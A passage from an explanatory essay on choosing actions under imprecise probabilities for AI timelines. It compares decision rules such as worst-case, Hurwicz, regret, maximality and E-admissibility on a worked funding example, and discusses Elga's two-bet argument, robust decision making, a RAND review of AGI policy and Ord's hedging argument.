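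Forecasters can't use this guarantee for AI timelines. Martin and colleagues assume a statistical model, which gives the probability of every possible set of data for each value of the unknown quantity. Satellite operators have one because they can study their instruments' errors. To have one for AI timelines, a forecaster would have to know how likely today's benchmark results were if the milestone arrives in 2035, and how likely they were if it arrives in 2060, which she can't know reliably under deep uncertainty.

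The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the possibility distributions of Experts 1 and 2, which came from judgment. It could cover a narrower question, such as how long a task a current system can complete with 80% success, because an evaluator can test the system on many tasks. Extrapolating from that result to an arrival date would still require judgment.

### A test with short-term milestones

Nobody can check a forecast about 2060 soon, but short-term questions could show whether ranges help at all. Suitable questions would resolve within two years and have an undisputed source for the answer. Examples include whether METR's 80% time horizon will pass a given length, whether an AI will reach a given score on a new benchmark, and whether spending on data centres will exceed a given amount. The benchmarks should be hard enough that the best systems won't reach the ceiling before the question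 closes.

The organisers could randomly assign forecasters to two groups. One would give a single probability for each question, and the other a lower value, an upper value and a best guess. Three comparisons would then be informative:

- The Brier scores of the single probabilities and the best guesses would show whether thinking about a range makes people more or less accurate.
- Among best guesses near 0.5, those with narrow ranges should come true about half the time on every topic. Those with wide ranges may come true far more often on some topics than on others. If there is no such difference, the widths probably carry little information.
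- The organisers could set several decisions in advance, with fixed costs and a fixed rule for acting on each format, and compare the losses.

An even easier test would be to repeat Friedman's analysis on the AI forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus have already collected. If rounding resolved forecasts to the nearest 0.2 did not make them less accurate, there would be little reason to publish more precise ones.

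The main obstacle is that AI milestones tend to arrive early or late together. The organisers would need about 85 independent questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true frequency of 0.35 from 0.5. But 85 questions whose outcomes had a correlation of 0.1 with each other would carry only as much information as 9 independent ones, by the formula that applied to experts with shared errors. The test would have to run for several years and include questions that don't all depend on the general speed of AI progress.

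## Choosing what to do with lower and upper values

People have to act on AI timelines long before anyone can score the forecasts. Suppose a funder must decide whether to prepare now for the milestone or wait. Preparing costs 30. Waiting costs 100 if the milestone arrives by the end of 2030 (E) and nothing otherwise. The funder has used Dempster's rule to combine the evidence from Experts 1 and 2, which gives a range of 0.20 to 0.50 for E. Both experts and the costs are invented.

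Preparing costs 30 whether or not E happens. If the funder had an exact probability p for E, the expected loss from waiting would be 100p, so she should prepare if p is above 0.30. But her range for p is 0.20 to 0.50, so the expected loss from waiting is between 20 and 50, which could be less or more than the cost of preparing.

### Rules that pick one option

Under the worst-case rule, the funder compares the highest expected loss of each option, which is 50 for waiting and 30 for preparing, so she prepares. If she compared the lowest expected losses, 20 and 30, she would wait. The worst-case rule suits someone who can't afford a large loss, but it ignores the lower value. A funder who knew nothing about E, and so gave it a range of 0 to 1, would pay any amount below 100 to avoid a possible loss of 100.

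The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise. The funder puts a weight w on the worst case and 1 − w on the best case, so waiting scores

50w + 20(1 − w) = 20 + 30w.

This is more than 30 when w is above 1/3, so she then prepares. The weight is meant to describe her caution, not her beliefs about AI. But *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) mentions a proposal to interpret the weight as the probability that the ambiguity will turn out badly for her. Under that interpretation, she has an exact probability for E again, because a weight of 1/3 is equivalent to a probability of 0.30.

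She could also try to limit her regret, which is the difference between her loss and the smallest loss she could have had. If E happens, waiting has a regret of 100 − 30 = 70. If it doesn't, preparing has a regret of 30. In Ronald Yager's version for belief functions, she multiplies each mass by the highest regret in its set and adds the results. The sets that contain E have a total mass of 0.50, so waiting scores 0.50 × 70 = 35. The sets that contain some other period have a total mass of 0.80, so preparing scores 0.80 × 30 = 24, which is lower, and she prepares.

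However, regret depends on what else she could have done. Suppose she could also make an investment that gains 50 if the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2030 and loses 200 if it has. The scores become 64 for preparing, 60 for waiting and 85 for the investment. Waiting now has the lowest score, so adding an investment she doesn't make has changed her choice to waiting. Denœux gives a similar example with shares and considers this a convincing reason to reject the regret rule for people who are completely ignorant.

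### Rules that leave the choice open

Peter Walley's maximality rule rejects an option only if some other option has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the credal set. Preparing is better above 0.30 and waiting is better below it, so the rule permits both. Isaac Levi's E-admissibility rule permits any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Waiting is best at 0.25 and preparing at 0.40, so this rule also permits both.

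Maximality and E-admissibility can give different results when there are three options. Suppose the funder could half-prepare for 10, which reduces the loss from an early arrival from 100 to 70. The expected loss is then 10 + 70p, which is lower than that of preparing fully if p is below 0.29 and lower than that of waiting if p is above 0.33. Neither of the other options is better than half-preparing under every distribution, so maximality permits it. But no value of p makes half-preparing better than both, so it isn't E-admissible.

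E-admissibility seems right here, because the funder could draw lots, with a 30% chance of preparing fully and a 70% chance of waiting. Her expected loss would then be 9 + 70p, which is 1 less than the expected loss from half-preparing, whatever p is.

In *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, Troffaes (2018) compares the rules on six bets about a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%. Maximality permits four of the bets and E-admissibility permits three. The worst-case rule picks a guaranteed payment that isn't E-admissible, because for every probability in the range some other bet is better. Troffaes also notes that a narrower range can only shorten the list of options that maximality and E-admissibility permit. The worst-case rule, by contrast, usually picks a single option even for someone who knows nothing about the probabilities.

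If both options are permissible, the funder's evidence doesn't settle the question, but she still has to choose. Levi's theory adds further conditions that depend on her values. For example, she could compare the E-admissible options and pick the one with the best worst case, which here is to prepare.

### How the combination rule can reverse the choice

The funder could instead convert the combined masses into a pignistic probability, which divides each mass equally among the periods in its set. Under Dempster's rule, E gets 0.20 + 0.20/2 + 0.10/4 = 0.325. Waiting then has an expected loss of 32.5, so she prepares. If she combines the same two experts' masses with Yager's rule, E gets 0.12 + 0.12/2 + 0.46/4 = 0.295. The expected loss from waiting falls to 29.5, so she waits.

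Dubois and Prade's rule gives E the same range as Yager's, 0.12 to 0.70, but a higher pignistic probability, 0.348. Unlike Yager's rule, it does not assign the experts' conflicting mass to X, so E gets a larger share of that mass. Two funders who used different rules would therefore make opposite choices despite having the same range for E.

The choice also depends on how the funder divides up the future.

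| Division | Dempster | Yager | Dubois–Prade |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and "not E" | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| The four periods | 0.325 | 0.295 | 0.348 |
| Single years from 2027 to 2100, then "later or never" | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Under all three rules, she prepares if there are two outcomes and waits if each year is a separate outcome. Denœux calls this choice of outcomes a critical and often overlooked design issue. He cites Wilson's proof that the pignistic result can range between the lower and upper values depending on how the outcomes are subdivided.

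The rules that use the whole range are more stable here. Whether the range is 0.20 to 0.50 or 0.12 to 0.70, the worst-case rule favours preparing and the permissive rules allow both options. Hurwicz's threshold moves only from 0.33 to 0.31.

All these rules treat the ends of the range as bounds on a probability, but ends calculated from masses combined as evidence may not be such bounds. Denœux offers another interpretation, in which the lower result is what the funder should expect if every undecided mass falls on the worst outcome in its set, and the upper result is what to expect if every one falls on the best. Under this interpretation, a funder can use the worst-case rule without claiming that the true probability lies between 0.20 and 0.50.

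### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argues that no rule of this kind is acceptable. In his example, a person gives rain tomorrow a probability range of 10% to 80%. She knows that she will receive two offers, one straight after the other, and that her opinion about the rain won't change in between:

- Bet A: she loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B: she wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

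If she accepts both bets, she gains $5 whatever the weather. If she had an exact probability, she would accept bet A if it were below 60% and bet B if it were above 40%, so she would always accept at least one. But her range extends below 40% and above 60%, so a permissive rule lets her refuse bet A, then refuse bet B, and miss the guaranteed $5.

The funder can make the same mistake. Suppose she has to decide whether to start a ten-year training programme before she decides whether to prepare. The programme gains 40 if the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2030 and loses 60 if it has.

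| Plan | Result if E happens | Result otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −100 | 0 |
| Programme only | −160 | +40 |
| Prepare only | −30 | −30 |
| Both | −90 | +10 |

Doing both is better than doing neither by 10 in each column. But the programme is a good investment only if p is below 0.40, and preparing is better than waiting only if p is above 0.30. Her range of 0.20 to 0.50 contains both thresholds, so a permissive rule allows her to do neither if she applies it to one decision at a time.

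Elga considers several ways to avoid this result and rejects them all. The person could bet as if her probability were the midpoint of her range, 45%. But she would then put an exact value, $45, on a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, although she adopted a range because her evidence didn't support an exact number. Alternatively, refusing bet A could narrow her range to 60–80%, so that she would accept bet B. But her refusal isn't evidence about the weather, any more than putting on a raincoat would be.

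An agent could also refuse bet A while planning to accept bet B. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. When Sally considers bet B, its possible payments are the same whether she has just refused bet A or never heard of it. He concludes that if she may refuse bet B in one case, she may refuse it in the other. He makes the same objection to a rule that allows refusing either bet but forbids refusing both.

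### Replies to Elga

Bradley and Steele argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Elga concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that his argument fails against the worst-case rule if the person using it looks ahead. If she accepts bet A, she will also accept bet B, because the pair guarantees $5 while bet A alone could lose money. If she refuses bet A, she will refuse bet B too and gain nothing, so she accepts both.

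The drawback is that someone who follows this rule will sometimes pay to avoid information. In the dilation example, seeing the painted coin widened Mark's probability for heads from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0 to 1. Suppose he can bet on heads, winning $15 or losing $10. Before looking, he expects to gain $2.50, so he would accept. After looking, his lowest expected value is a loss of $10, so he would refuse. He would therefore pay up to $2.50 to avoid having to look before deciding.

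In a July 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Elga's paper, a commenter suggested another solution. The person should accept bet A because she then cannot refuse both bets. If she refuses bet A, she may also refuse bet B, and she has no decisive reason to refuse bet A that would justify that risk. Another participant objected that a range was supposed to leave her free to accept or refuse. The commenter answered that it does when someone offers her bet A alone.

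This works, but the order of the offers determines what she must do, even though her evidence about AI is the same either way. If the funder's decision about the training programme comes first, she has to start the programme, and preparing is optional. If the decision about preparing comes first, the reverse is true.

The funder can do better by comparing whole plans. Starting only the programme is best if p is below 0.30, doing both is best from 0.30 to 0.40, and only preparing is best above 0.40. Doing neither is never best, so E-admissibility excludes it and permits the other three plans. Elga's objection about Sally still applies if the funder can reconsider halfway through, but an organisation can approve both decisions in one budget. The funder has to know about both decisions in advance, as Elga's example also assumes. His argument is a good reason not to apply a permissive rule to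 one decision at a time, but it doesn't show that the funder needs an exact probability.

### Robust decision making

So far, the funder has chosen from a fixed list of options. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed at RAND, is a method for improving the list. Analysts use a computer model to test a plan in hundreds or thousands of scenarios that differ in whatever the planners are unsure about. They look for conditions shared by the scenarios in which the plan fails, change the plan to deal with those conditions, and test it again. They don't need to assign probabilities to the scenarios first. At the end, they can ask how probable the failures would have to be to justify the cost of the change.

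The funder can do this on a small scale. Her first idea is to pay 10 now for groundwork and the other 20 only if she sees a warning sign. She tests this staged plan in four scenarios.

| Scenario | Prepare now | Wait | Staged plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives by 2030, with a warning | 30 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Arrives by 2030, without a warning | 30 | 100 | 110 | 48 |
| Doesn't arrive by 2030, no false alarm | 30 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
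| Doesn't arrive by 2030, false alarm | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The staged plan fails badly if the milestone arrives without a warning, because the groundwork is useless on its own. She therefore revises the plan. She now pays 18 upfront for the parts that take longest, which reduce the loss from 100 to 30 even if she never finishes the rest, and pays the remaining 12 only if she sees a warning.

Suppose the warning comes before at least half of early arrivals, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 20% if the milestone doesn't arrive by 2030. The revised plan's expected loss is then below 30 for every probability from 0.20 to 0.50. Preparing now is no longer E-admissible, although waiting still is. Finding a better plan has ruled out an option without any new evidence about when the milestone will arrive.

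The method depends heavily on the model and on what counts as failure. The revised plan passes in all four scenarios if the funder can tolerate a loss of 50, but fails in one if her limit is 40. A full analysis would also need a model of AI progress, which forecasters disagree about. Analysts can run several rival models, but they can't test a plan against possibilities that nobody has thought of.

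### What RAND recommends for AGI

In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts to build scenarios rather than treating them as exact estimates to optimise around. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and Sarma and colleagues propose treating AGI the same way.

Some investments are useful whenever AGI arrives, including technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking AI progress and forums for international coordination. Other policies make sense only on some timelines, such as strict near-term safety requirements if AGI arrives early, or a wait-and-see approach to jobs if it arrives later.

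The recommended timing also depends on the policy. Governments should base security measures on what AI systems have been shown to do, and assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. They should support research and infrastructure continuously. They can adjust employment policy as the economic effects appear, but have to build in advance the systems for doing so, such as better unemployment insurance.

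The advice on security is close to the worst-case rule. Sarma and colleagues defend it by arguing that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. They also warn that this kind of reasoning can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending, as it did for the funder who knew nothing about E.

Neither the recommendations nor the chapter on strategy uses a formal interval measure, whether lower and upper probabilities, possibility measures or belief functions. The chapter identifies robust investments by argument, without testing plans in simulated scenarios. This is adequate for cheap policies that would be useful on almost any timeline. For expensive ones, a government would also need to know how probable early arrival must be to justify the cost, and whether the experts' ranges lie above or below that threshold.

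Sarma and colleagues want governments to set concrete triggers for reassessing their plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. But they advise against automatic responses, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance and policy changed little when AI passed earlier ones. This caution may make the funder finish preparing too late if she responds to her warning sign by starting a year of discussion.

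They also recommend forecasts that are conditional on what governments do, since a 20% chance of an event doesn't show whether an action would change that chance. The decision rules above have the same limitation, because Troffaes assumes that the decision doesn't affect the uncertain outcome. That is reasonable for a funder whose preparations don't affect AI progress, but a government that could slow development would need a separate range for E under each policy.

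### Hedging with a single distribution

A forecaster can give much of the same advice without lower and upper values. In his essay for Forethought, Ord uses a single broad distribution to argue that governments, civil society and academics should do more to hedge against early arrival. He would give early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone justifies, because the world is least prepared for it now.

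Ord also thinks that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. A book, for example, needs about five years to have much effect. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving by then, so the risk of being too late lowers the book's expected value by only about 20%.

Maximizing ordinary expected value leads to hedging when extra spending brings diminishing returns. Suppose a funder divides a budget between work that helps only if the milestone arrives by 2030 and work that helps only if it arrives later or never. If each doubling of the money for either kind adds the same benefit when that kind is needed, the best split is proportional to the probabilities. A funder who gives E a probability of 0.2 should spend 20% of the budget on the first kind of work.

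But a broad distribution doesn't justify every hedge. Ord's distribution would give E a probability of just under 0.2, so the expected loss from waiting would be just under 20. A funder who used that distribution would not pay 30 to prepare.

Ranges and single distributions give different advice only when the decision is close. With a range of 0.20 to 0.50, the funder should prepare if preparation costs less than 20 and wait if it costs more than 50, and any single probability inside the range leads to the same choices. Between 20 and 50, the advice can differ. At a cost of 30, a Bayesian who gives E a probability of 0.25 waits, while someone who follows the worst-case rule prepares. The Bayesian would also spend 25% of the budget on early arrival, while someone who follows the worst-case rule would spend 50%.

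Bayesians can also express caution, by changing the size of the loss. If the funder decides that an unprepared arrival would be as bad as losing 150, then at a probability of 0.25 waiting has an expected loss of 37.5, so she prepares. This keeps her judgement about when AI will arrive separate from her judgement about how much harm it would do. Hurwicz's weight makes the two harder to separate, because readers can't tell whether a weight above 1/3 reflects her fear of the loss or a suspicion that the milestone will come early.
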